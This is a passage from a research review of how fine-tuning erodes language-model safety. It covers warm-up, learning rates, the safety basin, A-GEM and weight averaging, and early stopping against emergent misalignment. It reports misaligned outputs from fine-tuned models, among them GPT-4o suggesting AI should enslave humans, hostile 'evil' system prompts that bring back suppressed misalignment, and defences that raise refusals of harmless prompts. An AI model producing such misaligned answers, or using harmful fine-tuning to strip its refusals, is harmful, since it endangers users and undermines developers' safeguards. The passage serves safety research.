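The warm-up accounts for nearly all of the gain on SAMSum, where the new loss without it is no safer than plain fine-tuning. On the harmful examples, most of the protection comes from the new loss, and the warm-up has no effect. Anyone who tested the full method only on the harmless tasks, without the warm-up control, could easily have credited the new loss with a gain that came from the warm-up, a standard training option.

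The warm-up result also shows a weakness in the summed learning rate as a measure of dose. Ten steps of warm-up reduce the sum by less than 1%, the equivalent of about five full steps in a run of more than 600. Task scores on the three harmless datasets changed by at most 0.2 points, but harm on SAMSum fell to a sixth of its level without warm-up.

By contrast, schedules made little difference to emergent misalignment, even though some of Zhang and colleagues' runs had warm-ups of 30 or 80 steps. A likely reason is that their training data was itself harmful, as in the last row of the table. A gentler start can avoid accidental damage, but it can't stop a model from learning harmful behaviour that appears in every example.

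### The safety basin

Another explanation concerns how far the weights move. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, took four open chat models (from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families) and shifted their weights in random directions:

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha\,\hat d\,)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $\hat d$ is a random direction scaled to the size of each layer, $\alpha$ is how far the weights move, and $S$ is the share of 80 harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Safety stayed almost constant for small $\alpha$ and then collapsed, while general ability declined gradually. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin and proposed that fine-tuning is safe as long as the weights stay inside it.

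The idea gives a clear reason to use lower learning rates, since smaller steps leave the weights closer to the centre. It also predicts no harm at first and then a sudden collapse, but the measured curves don't look like that. On the harmful examples, harm was already at 22.4% after two steps, and on the harmless tasks it jumped early and then stayed near 15% or 25% instead of continuing to full collapse.

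Fine-tuning moves weights in particular directions, and it seems to damage safety with much smaller changes than random noise does. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was added to its weights. In the harmful fine-tuning run by Qi and colleagues, six steps at a learning rate of 2e-5 moved each weight by very roughly 0.00012, about 25 times less, and almost destroyed the model's safety. The two models differ, but a gap this large suggests that the direction in which weights move affects safety far more than the distance.

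The distance between the old and new weights can still be used to guarantee a minimum level of safety after fine-tuning. The Qwen paper derives this minimum, which is higher when the basin is wider. Because the minimum must hold even in the worst direction, it is a poor guide to how much safety a typical run will lose. *AsFT* (2025), a defence built on the basin idea, also defines the basin by random directions.

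### Curvature and divergence from the starting model

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory in which direction is central. They assume that safety depends strongly on a small number of directions in weight space and hardly at all on the rest. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights,

$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

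where the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sharply the model's answers to safety questions change along each direction.

Suppose the fine-tuning gradient initially has no component in the sensitive directions. The gradient changes as the weights move, so it can later push them into those directions. After training time $t$, this drift is proportional to $t^2$. Safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so it grows as $t^4$, and doubling a short run multiplies the loss by 16. If the gradient has a component in the sensitive directions from the start, drift grows in proportion to $t$ and safety loss as $t^2$, so doubling a short run multiplies the loss by four.

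The curve for harmful examples allows a rough check of the theory. The share of harmful answers had risen by 20.9 points after two steps and by 74.9 after four, which is 3.6 times as much. This is close to the factor of four that the theory predicts for data that attacks safety directly. But it is only one pair of measurements, and the share of harmful answers is not the quantity in the formula. The harmless tasks fit the fourth-power law less well, because the law implies a slow start and any slow start must have ended within the first ten steps.

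Springer and colleagues tested whether the overlap between a weight change and the sensitive directions could identify dangerous datasets, using two small models and seven datasets. They did not measure harm over time. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly identified the dangerous datasets, but it failed to separate one harmful selection of Alpaca examples from the harmless data. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly track harm, which is a serious limitation because most experiments on fine-tuning defences use LoRA.

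Their theory also connects safety to Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the starting model answers safety questions exactly as its developer wants, the expected loss of safety equals the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one on those questions. This result follows from the theory's definition of safety, not from an experiment. For a real model, divergence means only that the answers have changed, and the change could make them safer.

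Divergence on the user's data is a different quantity. Vennemeyer and colleagues penalised output changes with a KL penalty on this divergence. It prevented drift on the personality questionnaire but did not lower average vulnerability to jailbreaks on GSM8K. The penalty was very weak (coefficient 0.001), so a stronger one might have done better.

According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmless fine-tuning leaves intact the model's internal representation of which requests are harmful, but disrupts the late layers that turn this representation into a refusal. That would help explain why safety can disappear so quickly, and it leaves open the possibility that further training could restore refusals.

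### When harm falls again

A model sometimes starts refusing harmful requests again as training continues, even without a defence. Wang and colleagues inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions and left the harmless answers unchanged. When the keywords came at the end of each instruction, Llama-3.2-3B became more willing to answer harmful requests early in training, then largely recovered by step 300. It recovered only partly when the keywords were at random positions.

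The researchers think a fixed position offers a shortcut, because the model can learn to ignore whatever comes at the end of the instruction instead of learning to refuse less in general. A larger test on Llama-3.1-8B supports this. After 300 training steps on instructions with four keywords each, the model failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests if the keywords had been scattered through the instructions, and 5% if the same keywords had been grouped at the end. Each figure comes from a single run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

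Vishnubhotla and colleagues also saw harm fall in later epochs, as it sometimes did for the small models in the multilingual experiments, so an earlier checkpoint is not always safer. A study that compares a defence with plain fine-tuning at one arbitrary step may measure the plain model at a temporary peak in harm.

### Moving along a curve and changing it

A lower learning rate and a real defence can both reduce harm at a given step, but they do so in different ways. Imagine training in steps so small that the weights follow a smooth path $\theta(t)$, with $d\theta/dt = -g(\theta)$, where $g$ is the gradient. Multiplying the learning rate by a constant $c$ gives

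$$\frac{d\theta_c}{dt} = -c\,g(\theta_c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_c(t) = \theta(ct)$$

At $c = 0.5$, the model takes 200 steps to reach the point it would otherwise have reached in 100. It passes through the same weights in the same order, so each level of task performance comes with the same level of harm as before. When harm is plotted against task performance, a method that slows learning uniformly leaves the curve unchanged, but the model is less far along it after the same number of steps.

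The choice of training data can change the curve, meaning that it can reduce harm at the same task performance. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for 1,000 steps on 1,000 examples and varied the share of reworded instructions. The model failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests when a tenth of the examples were reworded, 30% when seven tenths were, and 94% when all of them were. Every run had the same number of steps, so the length of training can't explain the difference.

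Real training takes finite steps, and the warm-up result shows that this matters. On SAMSum, plain fine-tuning scored 51.7 on the task with a harmful-response rate of 23.4%, while fine-tuning with a warm-up scored 51.9 with a rate of 3.8%. By this definition the warm-up changed the curve, though it only adjusts the learning rate. A trivial baseline can therefore do better than it could by only moving the model back along a fixed curve.

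Whether a defence could plausibly work only by training the model less depends on when in training the comparison is made. With the reworded Alpaca data, harm was about the same at 300 steps as at 1,000. Slower learning could therefore explain a hypothetical drop in the harm score at step 1,000, from 2.47 to 1.5, only if the defence had cut the effective training to well below 300 steps, which should also show in task performance. Between the second and fourth steps of training on harmful examples, a small delay would be enough to explain a defence's gain.

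## How much safety does ordinary tuning preserve?

On at least one widely used model, well-chosen training settings protect safety about as well as added safety data does. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless instruction dataset Dolly. With poorly chosen settings, the harmful-response rate was 15.96%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation lowered it to 4.62%, compared with 4.81% for replaying safety data during training. On two other models, however, the tuned baseline was much less safe than a method that uses safety data.

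### Learning rate and batch size

Gradient accumulation means adding up the gradients from several batches before updating the weights. It has the same effect as a larger batch but needs less memory. Kim and colleagues were therefore adjusting both how far each step goes and how many examples it averages over.

Both had already made a large difference in the 2023 experiment with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Alpaca. The researchers repeated the one-epoch run with other settings, again with GPT-4 as judge:

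| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5e-5 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Without any defence, the worst of these eight combinations is almost three times as harmful as the best. A new method could look impressive or useless depending on which one is used as the plain fine-tuning baseline.

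Part of the pattern comes from the number of steps. One epoch on about 50,000 examples takes 3,125 steps at a batch size of 16 but only 391 at 128, so the runs on the left received more training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the run at 2e-5 with a batch size of 16 is safer than the run at 5e-5 with a batch size of 128 (23.6% against 34.2%), even though its summed learning rate is 3.2 times as high. The size of each step seems to matter separately from the total amount of training.

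The table does not show how well each model learned its task. Alpaca offers no obvious way to measure this, because its open-ended instructions have no standard answers to score against. This is one reason Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by task performance, on data where answers can be checked, before comparing safety.

### Ruling out a model that has merely learned less

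Kim and colleagues tested whether some models were safer only because they had learned less. They trained for longer at the low learning rates to give the models time to catch up on the task, and they report that the safer settings preserved task performance.

With infinitely small steps, the extra time would have brought the harm back too, because the weights would have followed the same path. But real steps are finite, and each gradient comes from a small batch, so it contains some error. Suppose that the true gradient $g$ stays roughly constant over $T$ steps, and that a single example's gradient differs from it by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$. With batch size $B$ and plain gradient descent,

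$$\text{systematic movement} \approx \eta\, T\, g, \qquad \text{random movement} \approx \eta\,\sigma\sqrt{T/B}$$

Dividing the learning rate by four and training for four times as many steps leaves the systematic movement unchanged but halves the random movement. Quadrupling the batch size at the same number of steps also halves the random movement. So a longer run at a lower learning rate can make the same progress on the task with less random movement.

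Whether the wandering damages safety is less clear. In the safety basin measurements, refusals failed only when random noise was much larger than a typical fine-tuning update. Large early steps could also be the cause, since a ten-step warm-up removed most of the harm from training on SAMSum. Lower learning rates would help in either case.

It is hard to rule out any contribution from under-learning on Dolly, because most of its instructions have no single right answer. Scores on general benchmarks would not rule it out either, since the original chat model would do well on those without any further training. Comparing models at equal loss on held-out Dolly examples would be a more direct test.

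### Sampling error

Kim and colleagues used keyword matching, which counts an answer as harmful if it lacks the usual refusal phrases. Their percentages fit a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a common collection of harmful instructions. Out of 520, 15.96% is 83 prompts, 4.62% is 24 and 4.81% is 25. The tuned baseline and the safety-data method therefore differ by one answer.

To judge whether such a difference could be chance, one can divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of the variation that comes from testing on a limited number of prompts:

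$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With $n = 520$, the results are:

| Comparison | Harmful answers | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, poor settings and tuned settings | 83 and 24 | 6.1 |
| Llama-2, tuned settings and replayed safety data | 24 and 25 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, tuned settings and A-GEM | 69 and 13 | 6.6 |
| Phi, tuned settings and A-GEM | 95 and 24 | 7.1 |

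The benefit of tuning on Llama-2 is far too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. The tie with replayed safety data is less conclusive. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 2.6 points in either direction, so either approach could be better by a couple of points, which is a lot when the rates themselves are below 5%.

A low baseline also leaves little room for a more elaborate method to show an advantage. A further drop from 4.62% to 2.70% is only ten fewer harmful answers, or about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. To reach that threshold, a method would have to cut harmful answers to 12, half as many as the tuned baseline.

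This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models face the same prompts. If all 14 requests that the safer model answered were also among the 24 that the other model answered, the ten-prompt gap would be hard to attribute to chance (about one chance in 500 on an exact test). If the two sets of requests didn't overlap, the gap would be unremarkable. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone, so it helps when researchers publish the results for each prompt.

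Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A standard error computed from 520 prompts covers only the error from sampling prompts, so it leaves out this variation. Repeating the training with several random seeds would capture some of it.

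Choosing the setting with the best safety score can also make tuning look safer than it is. If ten settings all had a true harmful-response rate of 6% and their test errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 4.4% on 520 prompts by luck alone. The effect is smaller when every model is tested on the same prompts, but it doesn't vanish. Anyone who picks settings by safety score should therefore test the chosen one again on fresh prompts. Picking by task score avoids most of the problem.

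The measured rate also depends on the test. In the 2023 experiment, the Llama-2 model trained on Alpaca at the recommended settings had a rate of 5.2% on AdvBench with keyword matching, and 16.1% on the researchers' own 330 requests with GPT-4 as judge. Before training, it had answered none of the AdvBench requests. So a rate near 5% on AdvBench means the model has lost some of its original safety, and it doesn't reliably predict how the model would do on a harder test. The 5.2% result also suggests that Kim and colleagues' tuned result is not unusually good for Llama-2, and that their 15.96% starting point was a weak version of plain fine-tuning.

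### Where safety data does better

On Qwen and Phi, the tuned baseline still had harmful-response rates of 13.27% and 18.27%. Average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), which uses a stored set of safety examples, had rates of 2.50% and 4.62%. These gaps of 11 and 14 points are about as large as the whole benefit of tuning on Llama-2, so the claim that good settings can replace safety data does not hold across models.

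A-GEM comes from continual learning, a field that studies how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. At each step, the training program computes one gradient on the user's data and another on the stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part from the user's gradient:

$$g_{\text{user}} \leftarrow g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\; g_{\text{safe}}$$

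A model with two weights might have a user gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 2). Their dot product is −2, so the correction adds (0, 1) to the user gradient, leaving (3, 0). The model still learns from the user's data through its first weight, but its second weight no longer moves in the direction that would raise the loss on the safety examples, so small steps don't raise that loss. The correction shortens the update slightly, from 3.16 to 3, but only along one direction, whereas a lower learning rate shrinks the whole update.

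Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested A-GEM more widely on harmless data. They first aligned Llama-2-7B themselves, using 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, film-review sentiment or Python code. For the first two tasks A-GEM kept 250 safety examples in memory, and for code it kept 500. They also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. Each cell below gives the harmful-response rate, judged by Llama Guard and averaged over three test sets, followed by the task score:

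| Task | Plain fine-tuning | A-GEM | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 66.0%, score 24.8 | 0.9%, score 22.6 | 44.8%, score 23.8 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 6.2%, score 95.4 | 1.6%, score 95.4 | 1.6%, score 92.2 |
| Python code | 46.4%, score 20.7 | 0.4%, score 20.7 | 8.7%, score 8.5 |

On sentiment and code, A-GEM matches the task score of plain fine-tuning exactly and is much safer, so learning less about the task can't explain its gain there. On mathematics, it solves 11 fewer of 500 problems, a difference of less than one standard error. On code, EWC removes most of the harm but also more than half of the task score, so learning less could explain its gain.

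These results still don't show how much A-GEM adds to a well-tuned baseline. Alssum and colleagues used the same settings for every task and model: three epochs, a batch size of 5 and a peak learning rate of 5e-5. On GSM8K that makes 3,000 small-batch steps, and in the Alpaca grid the smaller batches and the higher learning rate did the most damage. Alssum and colleagues' main comparison has no tuned version of plain fine-tuning, even though four of them had also worked on Kim and colleagues' paper. The 65-point gap on mathematics probably overstates A-GEM's advantage. The gaps of 11 and 14 points on Qwen and Phi are a better guide because they compare A-GEM with a tuned baseline.

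Other evidence suggests that checking for conflict at every step is important. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples disrupted refusals. In one model that had refused every harmful request before fine-tuning, choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least lowered the harmful-response rate from 83.0% to 54.2%, which is a real improvement but still far from safe. One plausible reason is that gradients change as the weights move, as they do in the theory of Springer and colleagues, so an example that is harmless to safety at the start may not be later. A selection made before training can't account for that change, whereas A-GEM measures the conflict again at every step.

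Tuning also reduced Llama-2's compliance with harmless prompts, from 80.48% to 74.76%. Some of the 59 harmful answers that tuning prevented may therefore reflect a model that refuses more of everything. The same problem affects methods that use safety data. After training on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples, Alssum and colleagues' plain model refused 1.3% of harmless but alarming prompts. The refusal rate was 14.4% with dark experience replay (DER), which trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on stored safety examples. It was only 3.0% with learning without forgetting, which penalises changes to the model's internal representations, and the harmful-response rate was almost the same as DER's (2.7% against 2.3%).

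Kim and colleagues' result for Dolly is also weak evidence about data that contains harmful examples. With 10% harmful data in the mathematics set, even A-GEM had a harmful-response rate of 16.6%, compared with 76.7% for plain fine-tuning. The trivial baseline that beat A-GEM here was mixing safety examples into the training data (5.8%), rather than lowering the learning rate.

### Averaging the weights

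Kim and colleagues went on to propose a method of their own, an exponential moving average of the model's weights. They attribute its benefit to a more stable path through training and to its keeping the safety of the original model. Whether it can do the latter depends on what exactly is averaged. The name fits at least three procedures, and one of them is the same thing as a lower learning rate. (The algebra below is a reconstruction and not taken from their paper.)

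Let $u_t$ be the change the optimiser makes to the weights at step $t$, and let $h$ be the share of the old weights that each averaging step keeps.

The usual version runs beside the training and never affects it. The program trains as normal and maintains a separate average, which becomes the final model:

$$\bar\theta_t = h\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-h)\,\theta_t$$

The original weights start with a share of 1 in this average, and each step multiplies that share by $h$, so after $t$ steps it is $h^t$. At $h = 0.25$, ten steps reduce it to about one millionth. The average then lags the latest weights by a mean of $h/(1-h)$ steps, or a third of a step, so it can't preserve the original model's safety for long. With $h = 0.99$, the lag matters more because it is about 99 steps, and the natural control is a checkpoint from that many steps earlier.

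Alternatively, the program can write the average back into the model after every step and continue training from there:

$$\theta_t = h\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-h)(\theta_{t-1} + u_t) = \theta_{t-1} + (1-h)\,u_t$$

The old weights cancel, so each step is multiplied by $1-h$, which is the same as multiplying the learning rate by $1-h$. This also holds for AdamW, because the optimiser's internal averages depend only on the gradients and its weight decay shrinks along with the learning rate. At $h = 0.25$, a learning rate of 2e-5 becomes 1.5e-5. If researchers had tuned the plain baseline over 1e-5, 2e-5 and 5e-5, this method could beat all three just because its effective learning rate falls between the first two.

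The remaining version averages each step with the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_t = h\,\theta_0 + (1-h)(\theta_{t-1} + u_t)$$

Writing $d_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$ for the distance moved so far gives $d_t = (1-h)(d_{t-1} + u_t)$. If every step is the same, $d_t$ approaches

$$d_\infty = \frac{1-h}{h}\,u$$

At $h = 0.25$ this is three steps. The model moves 2.8 steps' distance in its first ten steps and never gets past three, however long it trains. The same limit holds if the steps vary in direction, as long as none is larger than $u$.

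This version really does tie the model to its starting point. With plain gradient descent, it comes to rest where the pull of the user's data balances the pull of the original weights, which is also where the following penalised loss has zero gradient:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h}{(1-h)\,\eta}$$

Averaging with the original weights acts as a penalty on distance from them, and a lower learning rate makes the penalty stronger. Three steps may not move the model far enough to learn a difficult task. They may still be enough to damage safety if the data is harmful, since most of the damage in Qi and colleagues' run on harmful examples came within four steps.

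The right learning-rate control therefore differs between the versions. For an average written back at every step, it is plain fine-tuning at exactly $1-h$ times the learning rate, with the same schedule and number of steps. The two runs should agree apart from random variation, and any remaining gap would mean that their set-ups differ. A coarse search over learning rates does not replace this run. For averaging with the original weights, no constant reduction in the learning rate has the same effect, because a slower run eventually goes past the cap, so the plain model should stop at the same task performance or the same distance from the original weights.

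A related method averages the weights only once, after training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety while improving task performance. A simple average with $h = 0.25$ keeps three-quarters of the total movement. After 600 equal steps in one direction, the merged model would be 450 steps from the original weights, whereas averaging with the original weights at every step would leave it only three steps away. If merging improves task performance as well as safety, under-learning is unlikely to explain the safety gain. However, the fine-tuned model may have trained for too long, in which case an earlier checkpoint might improve both scores without merging.

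## Does stopping early prevent emergent misalignment?

Stopping early can prevent emergent misalignment when the harmful data is insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that large models often learn to write insecure code before they become measurably misaligned outside coding, so an earlier checkpoint can keep most of the skill without the broader misalignment. When the data is bad medical advice, misalignment appears within the first few training steps, so a model stopped in time learns much less of the task.

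### Insecure code and its side effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with insecure solutions. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. About 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were also misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

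To get a more reliable measure, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences on eight themes, such as deception and power-seeking. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored its 720 completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned).

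GPT-4o scored significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code, so it counted as emergently misaligned. Of 12 open models, two (DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B) were emergently misaligned with both random seeds, and three more with only one. The gap tended to grow with model size (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models), but this depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

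### One run, step by step

The clearest case for stopping early is DeepSeek-V3.1 with the first seed. At each saved checkpoint, Schreiber and Goldstein measured the alignment gap between the model and its secure-code twin. They also gave the model new coding tasks and scored how secure its code was. This score, $C$, falls as the model learns to write insecure code, so they defined

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{now}}}{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{end}}} \times 100\%$$

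By step 8, the model had trained on 1,024 of the 5,400 examples. Its task progress was already 93.3%, and the alignment gap was still close to zero. By step 12, task progress had reached 99.7%, but the gap had become significant. The gap then widened sharply to 3.06 points out of 10 at the end of training.

The last four-fifths of the run therefore added less than 7% of the skill but nearly all of the misalignment, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein call such models overtrained. Stopping at step 8 would cut the training dose to about a fifth of the full run's if the learning rate were constant, or about a third if it fell linearly to zero.

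### The seven affected runs

For each run that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint without a significant gap. They say they saved checkpoints every five steps, but the ones they selected in these runs all have step numbers that are multiples of four.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step (of 40) | Task progress there | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 3.06 |
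| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0% | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 2.29 |

In five of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint kept at least 90% of the skill, and the average was 93%. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs support the overtraining account best, because they had the largest final gaps and mastered the task very early.

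The last three rows are weaker evidence. None of the three models showed significant misalignment with its other seed, and their safe checkpoints come at steps 28 to 36, so stopping there skips only the last 10% to 30% of training. Misalignment that appears this late could be a real effect of overtraining, or it could be a modest gap that crossed the significance threshold near the end.

Developers can't fix the stopping point in advance, because it can differ between runs on the same data. Qwen3-235B's last safe step was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other. A developer would have to test the checkpoints of each run, and would also need a matching model trained on a harmless version of the data. Many real fine-tuning tasks have no harmless version.

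### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o early. They tried splitting the data and fine-tuning on one part after another, but small parts had no measurable effect and large ones skipped past the transition. Instead, they trained once at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The alignment gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

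If 3% of the default learning rate is enough to learn almost the whole task, the default trains the model far more than the task needs. Any new defence tested at that default could show a large gain just by slowing the training.

The size of the reduction is uncertain, however. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o scores 77.0 out of 100 on the same benchmark after training on insecure code and 90.4 after training on secure code, a gap of only 1.34 on the ten-point scale. If that were the starting gap, the remaining gap of 0.56 would be a reduction of 58%. The remaining gap is unlikely to be noise. If the 720 completions are independent, the effect sizes in the paper imply a standard error of 0.12 to 0.16, so 0.56 is more than three standard errors from zero. Under the rule for the open models, the slowly trained GPT-4o would probably still count as misaligned.

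### How safe is a "safe" checkpoint?

Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe when the gap between it and its secure-code twin has a p-value of at least 0.05. Failing to detect a gap is weaker evidence than showing there is none. At the end of training, Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99 with one seed and counted as unaffected (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-30B-Base had a gap of 1.00 and counted as misaligned because its scores were less noisy.

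The noisier the scores, the more misalignment a safe checkpoint can hide. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200, the final gap of 2.29 had a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.89. If the noise was similar at earlier checkpoints, any gap below

$$1.96 \times 0.89 \approx 1.7$$

would have passed as safe. The checkpoint at step 36 could thus have had three-quarters of the final misalignment.

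The search for a checkpoint adds to the problem because it goes backwards from the end of training and stops at the first checkpoint that passes. Suppose five late checkpoints are all misaligned, and the test detects each one 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the checkpoints on the same benchmark they used to declare them safe, so the reported results don't correct for such luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-V3.1, where every checkpoint after step 8 failed the test and the final gap was large.

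One way to keep the choice of when to stop training separate from the final evaluation is to monitor something other than the benchmark. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how far the internal activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters moved along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They used separate fine-tuning runs to learn how this movement relates to misaligned answers. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs on three datasets kept out of this calibration, the monitor raised an alarm by the time misalignment passed 6%.

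The monitor also did better than simpler signals such as training loss or the size of the weight change. Two Llama runs had drifted about equally far along the main direction, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The amount of training alone is therefore a poor guide to when to stop. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using their monitor to decide when to run a full safety test, but warn that it may need recalibration for new models or training methods.

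A checkpoint can also be safe on one test and not on another. Schreiber and Goldstein tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 had learned only 5.9% of the task at step 3, but it was significantly less truthful than its twin at every later checkpoint, including the step-36 checkpoint that passed the alignment test. Across the insecure-code runs, 13 became less truthful, seven became misaligned on the sentence test, and only five did both.

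In 11 of the 13 runs that lost truthfulness, an earlier checkpoint avoided the loss and kept 99% of the task skill on average. But in two of those 11, the checkpoint was at step 40, almost the end of the run. In the other two runs, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task, so stopping early could not help.

### Bad medical advice

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly misaligned. In 11 of them, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. On average, the models had made 38.6% of their progress by their last safe checkpoint. None had reached 90%, and the highest was GPT-OSS-120B, at 72.4%.

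These percentages measure the fall in training loss, whereas the insecure-code results measure skill on new tasks. A model might give convincing bad advice well before its loss has fallen most of the way, so 39% and 93% are not directly comparable. Still, a model can learn little in four steps, since even at a batch size of 128 it sees only 512 examples.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the early misalignment to overlap between the training data and the test. Many of the test's unfinished sentences are about harm and human safety, and training on reckless medical advice directly teaches something close to that. Truthfulness overlaps less with the training data, and it lasted longer. Seven of the 12 models lost it, and six of those had a safe checkpoint, at 88.1% of loss progress on average. Four of the six checkpoints came at 90% or later.

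Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because training on harmful medical advice also causes more misaligned answers than training on insecure code when the questions have little to do with medicine. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of harmful data. They tested it with the eight original questions from Betley and colleagues, such as what the model would wish for, each in three formats. The model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after insecure code, 19.8% after medical advice, 25.3% after legal advice and 26.3% after security advice.

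Insecure code thus seems to be an unusually weak trigger in small models, which may help explain why it consistently affected only two of 12 open models. Stopping early also works best on insecure code, so a provider who relied on those results would underestimate the risk from other data.

The form of the examples may matter as well as their subject. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. Code and medical advice also differ in length and format, which could explain some of the difference in timing.

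The kind of bad behaviour that appears first also varies. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, alignment scores usually fell before truthfulness did. The conference paper *Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B increased hallucination (made-up information) about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious traits appeared. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they measure different behaviours, but a stopping rule based on either measure alone could miss what the other detects.

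### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An early-stopped model may have avoided misalignment, or it may have learned it without showing it on ordinary tests. To find out, Schreiber and Goldstein gave DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that encouraged bad behaviour. The table shows the share of completions that scored 3 or lower:

| Model and prompt | Secure code | Stopped early | Fully trained on insecure code |
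|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" prompt | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, three hostile prompts | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much more like its secure-code counterpart than like the fully trained model, while the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved almost like its fully trained version. With 240 completions per prompt, a seven-point difference between the early-stopped and fully trained Qwen models is only about 1.5 standard errors. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early kept misalignment from forming in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only suppressed its expression in Qwen3-235B.

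In the DeepSeek result, the secure-code twin itself gave misaligned completions 22% of the time with no hostile prompt, and 60% to 64% of the time with prompts that mentioned secure or insecure code. Matching that twin shows that the insecure examples did little extra damage, but not that the model is safe to use.

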